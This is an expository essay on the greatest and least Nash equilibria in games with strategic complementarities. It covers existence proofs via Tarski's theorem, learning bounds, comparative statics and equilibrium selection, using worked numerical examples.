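# Greatest and Least Nash Equilibria in Games with Strategic Complementarities: Should Either Be Taken as the Prediction?

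## Why these games have a highest and a lowest equilibrium

A game with strategic complementarities is one in which each player's best choice rises or stays the same when the other players choose higher. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, list many examples from economics. Depositors have more reason to withdraw their money from a bank when others are withdrawing theirs. A firm gains more from raising its price when its competitors have raised theirs. A country gains more from additional weapons when its rival is well armed, and a manufacturer gains more from a technical standard that others already use.

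These games often have several equilibria, outcomes from which no player wants to deviate alone. Under standard conditions, one is the highest, where every player does at least as much as in any other equilibrium, and one is the lowest, where every player does no more than in any other. Economists often pick one of these two as the outcome to expect, guard against or estimate, though whether they should is disputed.

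### Actions, best replies and increasing differences

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs that depend on what everyone does. A profile lists one action for each player. A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest payoff given the others' actions. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if every action in it is a best reply to the others, an idea that goes back to Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). Nash let players randomise over their actions, which is called playing a mixed strategy. An equilibrium in which nobody randomises is an equilibrium in pure strategies, and many games have none.

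Comparing equilibria as higher or lower requires an order on actions. For prices, quantities or hours of effort, this is the usual numerical order. One action profile is at least as high as another if every player's action in it is at least as high. Some profiles cannot be ranked. If the first player chooses 2 and the second chooses 0 in one profile, and they choose 0 and 2 in another, neither profile is higher. A set of profiles may therefore have no highest or lowest member, so it takes a proof to show that the set of equilibria in these games always has both. The highest is called the greatest equilibrium and the lowest is called the least equilibrium. Together they are the extremal equilibria.

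The key assumption is increasing differences, which means that a player's gain from moving to a higher action does not shrink when the others move to higher actions. In symbols, if x′ > x, then u(x′, y) − u(x, y) does not fall as y rises, where u is the player's payoff, x and x′ are the player's own actions, and y is the others' actions. Yildiz's lecture *Supermodularity* checks the condition for firms that sell competing products and face linear demand. When a rival raises its price by one unit, the firm sells b more units and earns its price minus its unit cost on each. This extra profit is larger when the firm's own price is higher, so a higher rival price makes a price increase more attractive. For smooth payoffs, the condition is that the cross-derivative of a player's payoff with respect to their own action and any other player's action is non-negative.

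If an action has several components, such as a price and an advertising budget, the components must also complement each other. This condition, called supermodularity in the player's own action, requires that u(x) + u(z) ≤ u(x ∧ z) + u(x ∨ z) for any two actions x and z, where x ∧ z takes the lower of the two values in each component and x ∨ z the higher. It holds automatically when the action is a single number, because x ∧ z and x ∨ z are then just x and z in some order. Milgrom and Roberts define a supermodular game by these two conditions, continuity of payoffs, and the requirement that each action set be a complete lattice, which is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound inside the set. Any finite list of levels qualifies, and so does the interval from 0 to 1, provided it includes both endpoints.

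### From payoffs to best replies

Increasing differences are a condition on payoffs, but the existence proof uses best replies, so we need to connect the two. Suppose a player has finitely many levels to choose from. Let x be the player's highest best reply to y, and x′ the highest best reply to a higher y′. Suppose x′ were below x. Against y, going up from x′ to x does not lower the player's payoff, because x is a best reply. By increasing differences, the same step does not lower the payoff against y′ either. Then x is also a best reply to y′, which contradicts the choice of x′ as the highest. So the highest best reply never falls when the others go up. Much the same argument covers the lowest best reply, and Donald Topkis, who introduced supermodular games in 1979, proved the version for actions with many components.

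For example, suppose two players each choose a level from 0 to 6. The best replies to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are 1, 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 and 5, and each player's payoff is minus the squared distance between their own level and the best reply to the other player's level.

| Own level | Other plays 0, 1 or 2 | Other plays 3 | Other plays 4, 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −9 | −25 |
| 1 | 0 | −4 | −16 |
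| 2 | −1 | −1 | −9 |
| 3 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 4 | −9 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −16 | −4 | 0 |
| 6 | −25 | −9 | −1 |

Going up from 2 to 3 changes the payoff by −3 in the first column, 1 in the second and 5 in the third. In general, going up from x to x + 1 changes the payoff by 2(b − x) − 1, where b is the best reply. Since b never falls as the other player goes up, this change never falls either, so the game has increasing differences.

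If both players start at 6, the highest level, they move to 5, the best reply to 6. They stay there because 5 is the best reply to itself, so this is an equilibrium. If both start at 0, they move to 1 and stay there for the same reason. There is a third equilibrium at 3, which neither path reaches. The players cannot choose different levels in equilibrium, because the player at the lower level faces the higher one and would have to reply with a level at least as high as the other player's. The equilibria are therefore 1, 3 and 5. The greatest one exists because of the order of the actions, and neither player is better off in it, since all three give both players a payoff of 0.

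### The proof in general

The same argument works for any finite supermodular game. The sequence starts at the highest profile available, and each later profile consists of every player's highest best reply to the one before. The second profile is at or below the first, since the first is the highest. Highest best replies fall or stay the same when the other players' actions fall, so the third profile is at or below the second, and so on. Because there are finitely many profiles, the sequence must eventually stop changing. The profile where it stops is an equilibrium, since each player's action is a best reply to the others'.

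The last profile in the descent is also the greatest equilibrium. Any equilibrium e lies at or below the starting profile. Each action in e is a best reply to e, so it is no higher than the highest best reply to e, which is no higher than the highest best reply to the starting profile. Hence e lies at or below the second profile. By the same argument, e lies at or below every later profile, including the last. Similarly, starting from the lowest profile and repeatedly taking the lowest best replies leads up to the least equilibrium. The proof does not require the players to carry out these steps.

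With a continuum of actions, the descent may never end. It still converges to a limit because the action sets are complete, and continuity makes that limit an equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts argue that if some player could do strictly better than at the limit, that player could already have done better at some finite stage, which the construction rules out.

The game theory rests on a result about ordered sets from Tarski (1955), *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*. If a function f maps a complete lattice into itself and is increasing, meaning that f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≤ y, then it has a fixed point, a point where f(x) = x, and its fixed points themselves form a complete lattice. The greatest fixed point is the least upper bound of all points with f(x) ≥ x, and the least is the greatest lower bound of all points with f(x) ≤ x. Tarski had the theorem by 1939, as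 a generalisation of a 1927 result with Knaster about families of sets.

To prove this, let u be the least upper bound of the points with f(x) ≥ x. Any such x is at or below u, so x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u). This makes f(u) an upper bound too, and u ≤ f(u) because u is the least one. Applying f to both sides gives f(u) ≤ f(f(u)), so f(u) is also one of the points with f(x) ≥ x, and therefore f(u) ≤ u. Hence f(u) = u. In the seven-level game, the best reply is at least as high as the level itself at levels 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5, and the highest of these is 5. The best reply is no higher than the level itself at levels 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, and the lowest of these is 1.

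The theorem needs both of its hypotheses, that the lattice is complete and that the function is increasing. *A Characterization of Complete Lattices* (Davis, 1955) proved the converse: a lattice on which every increasing function has a fixed point must be complete. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* points out that the analogous theorem for decreasing functions is false. This is why games where players want to do less when others do more can lack a pure equilibrium. For example, suppose three players stand in a circle, and each chooses 0 or 1 and wants to differ from the next player. No set of choices satisfies all three, because two neighbours always choose the same number.

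Continuity lets the descent reach the highest equilibrium as the limit of an ordinary infinite sequence of steps, but Tarski's theorem holds without it. In *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems*, Cousot and Cousot (1979) showed that iteration can still reach the fixed points without continuity if the sequence continues past its first limit for as long as necessary.

In 1979 Topkis proved that a supermodular game with continuous payoffs and actions in finite-dimensional intervals has a largest and a smallest equilibrium, and he gave an algorithm for finding them. Vives (1990) used the same lattice methods to study the existence and order of equilibria without assuming quasiconcave (single-peaked) payoffs, on which the usual existence proofs for pure equilibria rely. Milgrom and Roberts then proved a stronger result, their Theorem 5. Suppose we delete every action that does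 worse than some other action whatever the other players do, and keep repeating this in the smaller game that remains. The profile of every player's highest surviving action is a Nash equilibrium, and so is the profile of lowest surviving actions. These are the same two equilibria that the descent and the climb reach.

### The three-level game

In the seven-level game the players have no stake in which equilibrium they reach. A smaller example, the three-level game, gives them one. Two players each choose 0, 1 or 2, and the payoffs to either of them are these:

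| Own action | Other plays 0 | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | −3 | 3 | 10 |

Going from 0 to 1 changes a player's payoff by −2 if the other plays 0, by 3 if the other plays 1 and by 4 if the other plays 2. Going from 1 to 2 changes it by −4, −3 and 2, respectively. Both changes increase with the other player's action, so the game has increasing differences. Each action is the only best reply to itself, since 0 gives the highest payoff in the first column, 1 in the second and 2 in the third. The pure equilibria are therefore both players at 0, both at 1 and both at 2, with payoffs of 3, 6 and 10 for each player.

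The descent from the top and the climb from the bottom both stay where they start, at 2 and 0 respectively. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that this can happen. When the highest and lowest profiles are themselves equilibria, knowing that play lies between them rules nothing out.

The three-level game also has equilibria in mixed strategies. If each player chooses 0 with probability 3/5 and 1 with probability 2/5, actions 0 and 1 both give an expected payoff of 3 and action 2 gives −0.6, so neither player can gain by changing. Another equilibrium mixes 1 and 2, with probabilities 2/5 and 3/5, and gives an expected payoff of 7.2. Both lie between the extremal equilibria. In any supermodular game, no mixed equilibrium puts positive probability on an action above the greatest pure equilibrium or below the least. The extremal equilibria are therefore pure, and predicting either one means predicting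 a definite action for each player.

In both examples the players do the same thing in equilibrium. A game is symmetric if exchanging the players' names changes nothing. *Strategic complementarity in games*, a survey by Vives and Vravosinos (2024), reports that in the highest and lowest equilibria of a symmetric supermodular game, all players always take the same action. This follows from the proof above, because the descent starts from a profile in which all players do the same, and identical players have identical highest best replies at each step. In some games, identical players can act differently in the equilibria in between. But according to the survey, every equilibrium is symmetric if actions are single numbers and the gain from choosing a higher action strictly increases with the others' actions.

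### The equilibria between the extremes

Tarski's theorem also describes how the equilibria between the highest and the lowest are ordered. Zhou (1994), in *The set of Nash equilibria of a supermodular game is a complete lattice*, proved the result in the title by extending the theorem to players with several best replies. Given any two equilibria, there is a lowest equilibrium above both and a highest equilibrium below both, even when neither is higher than the other. Yu (2024), in *Existence and Structure of Nash Equilibria for Supermodular Games*, found that Zhou's proof relied on a false statement about compact sets in lattices and repaired the proof. Yu's version also covers games in which one player's choice limits what another can choose. The error did not affect the result for finite games, and the equilibria of every finite supermodular game form a lattice.

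Taking each player's lower action from two equilibria does not always produce another equilibrium. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026) gives an example in which six players on a network each choose a low or a high action, and each prefers high only if more than 60 per cent of their neighbours choose it. Player 2 is in the centre, next to players 3, 4 and 6. Player 4 is also next to player 5, and player 6 is also next to player 1. There are four equilibria: everyone chooses low; everyone chooses high; players 2, 3, 4 and 5 choose high while 1 and 6 choose low; and players 1, 2, 3 and 6 choose high while 4 and 5 choose low. Taking the lower actions from the last two leaves only players 2 and 3 choosing high, and player 2 would then switch to low because only one of their three neighbours chooses high.

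Neither of the last two equilibria is higher than the other. If each player takes the lower of their actions in the two, only players 2 and 3 are on high. This is not an equilibrium, because player 2 now has only one neighbour out of three on high and switches to low, after which player 3 does too. Everyone is then on low, which is the highest equilibrium below the original pair. Neary proves that this procedure always works in games with two actions and unique best replies. Players start from the lower actions and revise only downwards to reach the highest equilibrium below the pair, or start from the higher actions and revise only upwards to reach the lowest equilibrium above it.

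Anyone ranking equilibria can compare the greatest and the least with all the others, but two equilibria in between may have no order, as the example shows. The greatest and least equilibria are also convenient to refer to, because any supermodular game has exactly one of each. "The middle equilibrium" is well defined in the three-level game but not on Neary's network.

### Weaker assumptions

Much recent work weakens the assumptions behind the greatest and least equilibria, whose existence turns out to be fairly robust. *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019, revised March 2026) replaces the lattice with a looser structure, in which any two elements must have a minimal upper bound and a maximal lower bound but may have several of each. Any compact set with a highest and a lowest element qualifies. The equilibria may then no longer form a lattice, but a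 greatest and a least one still exist. The looser structure is particularly suited to mixed strategies, because lotteries over actions with several components do not form a lattice under the usual ordering. Che and colleagues prove that the set of all equilibria, pure and mixed, has a largest and a smallest element and that both are pure. Milgrom and Roberts had proved this for continuous payoffs, but the new proof does not require continuity.

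*Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) also finds a largest and a smallest equilibrium in games with a large population of players who hold private information. *On Strategic Complementarities In Discontinuous Games With Totally Ordered Strategies* (2017) relaxes both the continuity and complementarity conditions and still obtains a pure equilibrium.

Sometimes we can guarantee only a lowest equilibrium. Suppose two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one takes the whole market. If the rival charges less than my cost, I am content with any price above the rival's, however high, because I sell nothing and lose nothing. If the rival then raises its price above my cost, I want to undercut it, so my highest best reply falls and the descent from the top no longer works. My lowest best reply, though, does not fall as the rival's price rises. Che and colleagues have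 a one-sided version of their fixed-point theorem for this case, which guarantees a smallest fixed point but not a largest.

A more serious problem for predicting the greatest or least equilibrium is that it may fail a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. The game theorist Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium perfect if it is a limit of equilibrium play in which every player makes small mistakes, as those mistakes shrink toward zero. Consider two players who each get 1 if both choose high and 0 otherwise. Both choosing low is the least equilibrium, since neither can gain by moving alone. But any chance that the other player chooses high makes high the better choice, so the least equilibrium is not perfect. Che and colleagues prove that perfect equilibria in pure strategies exist for a broad class of supermodular games. They could not prove that there is always a greatest or least one, because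 different patterns of small mistakes may lead to limits that cannot be ranked, and the question remains open in their paper.

Perfection also requires stronger assumptions about payoffs. Extremal Nash equilibria usually still exist when increasing differences is weakened to single crossing, which requires only that if a player gains by raising their action when others' actions are low, they also gain by doing so when others' actions are higher. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (2025) studies games with private information and perfect equilibria in which higher information leads to higher actions. Such an equilibrium exists if payoffs have increasing differences and are supermodular in the player's own action, but single crossing does not guarantee one, even with only two actions.

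### The selection problem

Some supermodular games have only one equilibrium, so the greatest and the least coincide and there is no need to choose between them. Milgrom and Roberts show that this is true of price competition between firms with differentiated products under several common forms of demand, including linear demand.

When the greatest and least equilibria differ, the existence proof gives no reason to expect either. It starts from the top and the bottom because those are convenient starting points. Which equilibrium counts as greatest or least also depends on how the analyst orders the actions. When two firms choose quantities, each usually wants to produce less if the other produces more, which is the opposite of strategic complementarity. But the game becomes supermodular if the analyst reverses the order for the second firm, so that a smaller output counts as higher. The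 greatest equilibrium is then the one where the first firm produces most and the second least, which is the best equilibrium for the first firm and the worst for the second. Vives and Vravosinos add that most games count as games of strategic complementarities if one may choose the order after seeing the equilibria, although they do not think this very useful in practice.

So a prediction needs a further premise. The premise might be that the players all prefer one of the equilibria, as they do in the three-level game, or that the game's designer has to plan for the worst. It might also concern where play begins or how sure the players are of each other's payoffs. In the three-level game, a player who expects the other to choose 0 should choose 0 and earn 3, and a player who expects 2 should choose 2 and earn 10. If both players expect 0, both will be correct, and the same is true of 1 and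 2. The selection problem is to determine which of these three expectations the players will hold, and why.

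## The view that they are limits on behaviour, not predictions

One response to the selection problem is to treat the greatest and least equilibria as limits on what players do, without claiming that play will reach either. Milgrom and Roberts take this view because no single theory of behaviour fits every game. When strangers meet in a game without precedent, each has to work out what the others might do, and there is little reason to think they will guess correctly. When an institution has drawn in new participants for years, newcomers can go by how earlier ones behaved. Most games have imperfect precedents, so people combine reasoning with observation. Economists have separate theories for these situations, but in a supermodular game they all imply the same upper and lower limits on behaviour.

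### Players who reason

Repeatedly deleting dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the others do, leads to the same limits as the descent and the climb because it follows the same steps. Suppose b is a player's highest best reply when everyone else is at the top, and z is any level above b. Then z does worse than b when the others are at the top. By increasing differences, going up from b to z is no more attractive when the others are lower, so z does worse than b whatever the others do, and the player can discard it. Once every player has done this, the top is lower and the same argument applies again.

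In the seven-level game, level 5 gives more than level 6 in every column of the payoff table, and level 1 gives more than level 0. Once levels 0 and 6 are eliminated, no remaining level dominates another, so levels 1 to 5 survive, although only 1, 3 and 5 are equilibria.

An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief that gives weight only to the other players' rationalizable actions. Level 2 is rationalizable because a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose 1 or 3 expects −1 from choosing 2 and −2 from choosing either 1 or 3. Level 4 is too, for a player who thinks 3 and 5 are equally likely. Two players could therefore choose 2 and 4 without any mistake in reasoning, each having guessed wrong about the other.

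In Robert Aumann's concept of correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a profile from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player their own part of it, and no player gains by disobeying. For example, the mediator might choose (3, 3) half the time and otherwise pick (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3) or (3, 2) with equal probability. A player told to choose 2 knows that the other is equally likely to have 1 or 3, so 2 is best. A player told 1 knows that the other has 2, so 1 is best. A player told 3 thinks the other has 3 with probability 4/5 and 2 with probability 1/5, so 3 is best.

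Under this arrangement the players choose different levels half the time, which never happens in a pure equilibrium. But no mediator can get anyone to choose 0 or 6, because a player told to take a dominated action does better by disobeying. A mixed equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator draws each player's action independently of the others', so the same limits apply.

### Players who learn

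In theories of learning, players act on what they have seen. In the oldest, which Cournot used in 1838, each player expects the others to repeat their last move and plays a best reply. Milgrom and Roberts find this unsatisfying because players can keep making systematic errors without noticing. In fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, players expect the others to choose each action as often as they have in the past. Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle for ever in some games.

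Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 8 covers both of these theories, as well as Bayesian learning and many others, because it assumes so little about the players. Play is adaptive if, for any starting date, every choice from some later date on lies within the range of choices that play since the starting date could justify. A choice is justified if no single alternative would have done better against every combination of actions within the ranges that the players have used since the starting date.

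For example, suppose a market has three firms. In some periods firm two has charged 2 and firm three 5, and in others firm two has charged 3 and firm three 4. Firm one can then justify any price that is best given some belief in which firm two charges between 2 and 3 and firm three between 4 and 5. The belief may give weight to pairs of prices that firm one has never seen, such as 3 and 5.

This condition rules out a player who keeps responding to something the others stopped doing long ago. It also rules out endless experiments, but if players do keep experimenting, the theorem still holds for the dates on which nobody is experimenting. Players need not know each other's payoffs, or even how many other players there are.

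The proof is another version of the descent from the highest profile and the climb from the lowest. All play lies between these two profiles. If play is adaptive, then after some date it lies between the lowest best replies to the lowest profile and the highest best replies to the highest. Applying the argument again to play after that date narrows the range further. In a finite game, the bounds reach the least and greatest equilibria after finitely many rounds, so from some date on, play stays between those equilibria.

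Play need not settle down once it is between the least and greatest equilibria. In the three-level game, suppose one player starts at 0 and the other at 2, and each replies to the other's last choice. They then swap actions every round, for ever. Each alternately earns 4 and −3, an average of 0.5, when even the least equilibrium would give them 3. The theorem limits the players' actions, but their average payoffs can still be lower than in any equilibrium.

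Learning does rule out some outcomes between the limits. In *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, Echenique and Edlin (2004) studied equilibria in which at least two players randomise, in games where the gain from a higher action strictly increases with the others' actions. The three-level game has an equilibrium in which both players mix 0 and 1, choosing 1 with probability 2/5. If both come to think that the other chooses 1 slightly more often than that, 1 becomes strictly better than 0, and both choose it. Each sees the other choose 1, has no reason to lower their estimate, and chooses 1 again, so play never returns to the mixture. Chance alone could start this, because under the mixture both players choose 1 in 16 per cent of rounds, and runs of such rounds will occur.

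The result assumes that players maximise their current payoff given their current beliefs, and that they do not lower their expectations after seeing play at least as high as anything they had thought possible. Fictitious play satisfies the second assumption, and so does Bayesian updating if the player can rank possible opponents by how high they tend to play. A common defence of mixed equilibria, due to John Harsanyi, is that players who seem to randomise may be responding to small private differences in payoffs. Echenique and Edlin show that these equilibria are unstable too, provided the differences are small relative to the error in beliefs.

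The extremal equilibria are pure, so discarding mixed equilibria does not change the limits. In *Mixed Equilibria in Games of Strategic Complementarities*, Echenique (2000) applied the stricter standard of convergence that economists use for learning mixed strategies and found that it does not, in general, narrow Milgrom and Roberts's limits. An analyst who knows where play begins can sometimes narrow them.

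### How much the limits exclude

In some games, such as price competition with linear demand and Milgrom and Roberts's arms race, the limits coincide and give a precise prediction. In the arms race, each country benefits from having more weapons than its rival and pays to build them. Because the game is symmetric, its extremal equilibria are symmetric, so we need only consider equilibria in which the two countries are equally armed. The gap between them is then zero, and the benefit of one more weapon is the same however many each side has. The cost of one more weapon rises with the number being built, so it equals the benefit at only one rate of building. The arms race therefore has a single equilibrium, and adaptive play converges to it from any starting point.

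The limits of the three-level game, by contrast, exclude nothing, and many games fall in between. In Milgrom and Roberts's version of a model by Peter Diamond, N traders choose how hard to search for trading partners, and each trader's benefit is a constant α times their own effort times the total effort of the others. A trader gains nothing by searching if nobody else does, so zero effort is always an equilibrium and the lower limit excludes nothing. The upper limit may still exclude some high levels of effort. If each trader's payoff is this benefit minus x³/3, where x is their own effort, then in the only other equilibrium every trader chooses effort α(N − 1), assuming that much effort is possible, and no adaptive process keeps effort above that level in the long run.

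The gap between the limits can matter a good deal to the players. Milgrom and Roberts describe a firm whose managers each control some of its decisions and all want to maximise its profit. The most profitable plan is an equilibrium. If it is the only one, managers who learn adaptively will find it without anyone coordinating them, but if there are others, the managers may get stuck at a less profitable one.

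### How the limits move

Applied economists often use comparative statics to study how behaviour changes when a tax, a cost or a technology changes. Suppose that raising a parameter t, such as a subsidy, never reduces any player's gain from moving to a higher action, given the others' actions. Then, by Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 6, neither the greatest nor the least equilibrium falls when t rises.

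This follows from Tarski's description of the highest and lowest fixed points. The greatest equilibrium is the least upper bound of the profiles whose highest best reply is at or above them. Raising t never lowers best replies, so every profile in this set stays in it, and the greatest equilibrium cannot fall. The least equilibrium is the greatest lower bound of the profiles whose lowest best reply is at or below them. Raising t can only remove profiles from this set, so the least equilibrium cannot fall either. In the search model, a higher α raises the greatest equilibrium and leaves the least at zero.

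Applied papers report extremal equilibria in large part because an economist can tell which way both will move without solving for either. According to Vives and Vravosinos, Nocke and Schutz study mergers using a model of firms that each sell several products, and its comparative statics also concern the extremal equilibria.

The equilibria in between have no such guarantee. In the seven-level game, suppose a subsidy raises the best replies to 2 and to 3 by one step each.

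| Other player's level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Best reply after | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The subsidy changes the equilibria from 1, 3 and 5 to 1, 2 and 5. Every best reply has gone up or stayed the same, and the greatest and least equilibria have not changed, but the middle equilibrium has fallen from 3 to 2. An economist who assumed that players were always at the middle equilibrium would conclude that the subsidy reduces activity.

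The theorem supports weaker conclusions if the extremal equilibria are treated only as limits. If we know only that play lies between 1 and 5 both before and after the subsidy, players could have moved from 4 to 2. To conclude that play rises, we need to know something about how players respond to the subsidy.

### Which equilibria move the wrong way

Suppose both players are at 3 when the subsidy is introduced. The best reply to 3 is now 4, so they move to 4, and then to 5, the best reply to 4. The middle equilibrium has fallen to 2, but players who start from the old one end up at the greatest one. Echenique (2002), in *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle*, studied this kind of adjustment in general, where an increase in the parameter starts a learning process that leads to higher actions. At the old equilibrium, each player's new best reply is at least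 as high as their current action, and when players move up, best replies do not fall.

Echenique also proved that if a way of picking equilibria does not rise with the parameter, it must pick unstable ones. An equilibrium is locally stable if play returns to it after a small disturbance. In the seven-level game before the subsidy, the middle equilibrium at 3 is unstable because if both players slip to 2, they go on to 1, and if both slip up to 4, they go on to 5. After the subsidy, the middle equilibrium is at 2 and is also unstable, because if both players slip up to 3, they go on to 4 and then 5. The apparent fall from 3 to 2 therefore compares two outcomes that players would be unlikely to stay at.

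Paul Samuelson argued in 1941 that economists could get definite comparative statics by restricting attention to stable equilibria, which he called the correspondence principle. His version suited smooth models with one variable. Vives and Vravosinos describe Echenique's version as a global one for many variables. Echenique (2004) proved a partial converse in *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities*. Under additional regularity conditions, equilibria that rise with the parameter are stable.

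Players whose actions rise with a subsidy need not be at an extremal equilibrium. Kwong (2014), in *A correspondence principle for cooperative differential equations*, proved for a class of models that includes adaptive play in games with strategic complementarities that every locally stable equilibrium responds in this way, and a stable equilibrium can lie between the least and the greatest. Suppose players choose levels from 0 to 8, and the best reply is 1 to levels 0 to 2, 4 to levels 3 to 5, and 7 to levels 6 to 8. The equilibria are 1, 4 and 7, and each attracts players from the levels next to it. If a subsidy raises every best reply by one, the equilibria become 2, 5 and 8. All three rise by one, so an observer who sees only this change cannot tell which equilibrium the players were at.

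Stability does not solve the selection problem either. According to *On the Existence of Stable Equilibria in Monotone Games*, a locally stable equilibrium exists under very general conditions, though some games with strategic complementarities have none. When a game has several equilibria, none of them attracts play from every starting point. The least or greatest equilibrium may also be unstable. In the search model with cubic costs, for example, zero effort is the least equilibrium, but if everyone makes even a tiny effort, each player's best reply is a larger effort, and play rises to the greatest equilibrium.

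### The order is the analyst's choice

All of these results take the order of the actions as given. Echenique (2001), in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, objects that games have no built-in order. Analysts add one so that the theory will apply, and Echenique proves that, given enough freedom in choosing the order, they can do this for any game with two or more pure equilibria. The analyst makes one equilibrium the lowest profile and another the highest, and leaves all the other profiles unranked against each other. Any two ranked profiles then include the lowest or the highest, and since each of these is a best reply to itself, best replies never fall when play moves to a higher profile. The game therefore has strategic complementarities in the sense that best replies are increasing, and the two chosen equilibria are the least and the greatest.

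Under this order the limits exclude no outcomes, and in some games no other order would make them exclude any. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If they start mismatched and each gives the best reply to the other's last choice, they swap choices and remain mismatched. An order that ranked one mismatch above the other would have to reverse that ranking after the swap, so the two must be unranked. Only the two equilibria can then be the top and bottom of the order, and every outcome lies between them.

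Some games do not have complementarities under any order of the actions. Matching pennies, in which one player wants to match the other and the other wants to differ, is an example because it has no pure equilibrium. But Echenique shows that, leaving aside coincidences in payoffs, every game with two players, two actions each and a pure equilibrium has complementarities under some order. The later version, *A characterization of strategic complementarities* (2004), extends this to nearly all finite two-player games with an ordinal potential, a single function that rises exactly when either player gains by changing action.

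The objection has less force against supermodular games, which must satisfy stricter conditions. Echenique ranks whole profiles and requires only that best replies rise, whereas a supermodular game needs an order on each player's own actions and increasing differences in payoffs. In the three-level game, each action is the only best reply to itself, so best replies rise under any order that the two players share, and any of the three equilibria could be the highest. But if we rank 1 lowest, then 0, then 2, going up from 1 to 0 changes a player's payoff by −3 if the other plays 1, by 2 if the other plays 0 and by −4 if the other plays 2, so the game no longer has increasing differences. Only the usual order and its reverse preserve increasing differences, so the equilibrium at 1 stays in the middle, though the analyst can still choose whether to call 0 or 2 the greatest.

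The analyst has a similar choice in the Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose quantities. The game becomes supermodular if the analyst reverses the order for the second firm, but reversing it for the first firm works equally well. The same two equilibria are the extremes in both cases, but the greatest under one order is the least under the other. As limits, they allow each firm the same range of outputs either way. A rule that players will choose the greatest equilibrium, however, would favour the first firm under one order and the second firm under the other, even though the game is the same. Economists have used this reversal to estimate a model of store entry by two retail chains. It does not work with three firms, because at least two would have to share an order, and each of those would still want to produce less when the other produced more.

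The usual reply to the objection is that many applications have a natural order, such as the order on prices or hours of effort, which nobody constructs after looking at the equilibria. Vives and Vravosinos accept that the theory covers far fewer games if the natural order is part of the game's description, since in many games best replies do not move in one direction. But complementarity then becomes a claim that evidence can contradict. They report that Amiti and colleagues found strong complementarities in pricing among large Belgian manufacturing firms and none among small ones.

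Evidence about how players respond to change also limits the choice of order. Suppose a policy moves the players from equilibrium e to equilibrium e′, and we want an order in which the policy raises best replies and e′ is higher than e. No such order exists if the best reply to some profile was e′ before the policy and is e after it, because the policy would have lowered the best reply to that profile. Echenique uses this example to show that complementarities can have content when combined with further information about a game, even though they predict very little alone.

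A natural order is not always obvious, however. In the arms race over several periods, one could rank a country's plans by the weapons it holds or by the weapons it buys in each period. Milgrom and Roberts note that the game is supermodular only under the first ranking. A natural order also does not always have a natural direction. In a bank run, an analyst can count either withdrawing money or leaving it in the bank as the higher action. The run is the greatest equilibrium under the first choice and the least under the second, but the range of behaviour between the two equilibria is the same.

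## The case for the greatest equilibrium: everyone prefers it

In many applications, the players all prefer the same equilibrium. Traders looking for partners do best when everyone searches hard, and firms selling competing products do best when all their prices are high. Under one extra condition, it can be proved that every player prefers the greatest equilibrium to any other. This seems to make it a natural prediction, but it is much harder to establish that the players will play it.

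### Why higher equilibria pay more

The extra condition is positive spillovers, which means that each player's payoff rises or stays the same when the others choose higher actions. This differs from strategic complementarity. A rival's price increase has a positive spillover if it raises my profit at my current price, even if it gives me no reason to raise that price.

Suppose a game has two equilibria, one higher than the other. In the lower one a player chooses a and the others choose b, and in the higher one the player chooses a′ and the others choose b′. If the others move up from b to b′ while the player stays at a, the player's payoff does not fall, because spillovers are positive. If the player then moves from a to a′, the payoff again does not fall, because a′ is a best reply to b′. So u(a, b) ≤ u(a, b′) ≤ u(a′, b′).

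The argument works for every player, and the greatest equilibrium is higher than all the others, so it is the best for everyone. Likewise, the least is the worst for everyone. This is Theorem 7 in Milgrom and Roberts, who omit the proof as obvious and credit Cooper and John with an earlier version for macroeconomic models.

The theorem requires only that a player at their lowest action does not lose when the others raise theirs, which is slightly weaker than what I have assumed. Increasing differences extend this to the player's higher actions. If higher actions by the others make raising my own action more valuable to me, then a higher action of mine also makes their increase more valuable to me. So if their increase does not harm me at my lowest action, it does not harm me at any higher one.

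To check the three-level game, we therefore need only the payoffs to action 0. These are 3, 3 and 4 as the other player's action rises, so they never fall. The payoffs to actions 1 and 2 never fall either, and the equilibrium payoffs of 3, 6 and 10 rise from the least equilibrium to the greatest, as the theorem predicts. The seven-level game fails the test because a player at 0 gets −1, then −9, then −25 as the other player's action rises, and its greatest equilibrium gives no higher payoff than the others.

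The proof does not require the lower profile to be an equilibrium. With positive spillovers, the greatest equilibrium gives a player at least as much as any outcome in which the others' actions are no higher than in that equilibrium. This includes mixed equilibria, such as the two in the three-level game with payoffs of 3 and 7.2, and any play by adaptive players in a finite game once they have settled between the least and greatest equilibria. Payoffs can, however, fall below those of the least equilibrium, as they do for the players who keep swapping 0 and 2.

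### The best equilibrium may still be a poor outcome

The theorem compares equilibria only with each other and with strategy profiles below the greatest one. If the players could act jointly, they might all prefer even higher strategies. In the search model with cubic costs, let c = α(N − 1) be the effort each trader makes in the greatest equilibrium. Each then earns 2c³/3. If everyone doubled their effort to 2c, each would earn 4c³/3, twice as much. But a trader who expects the others to choose 2c does best with about 1.41c, so the traders would not keep to 2c.

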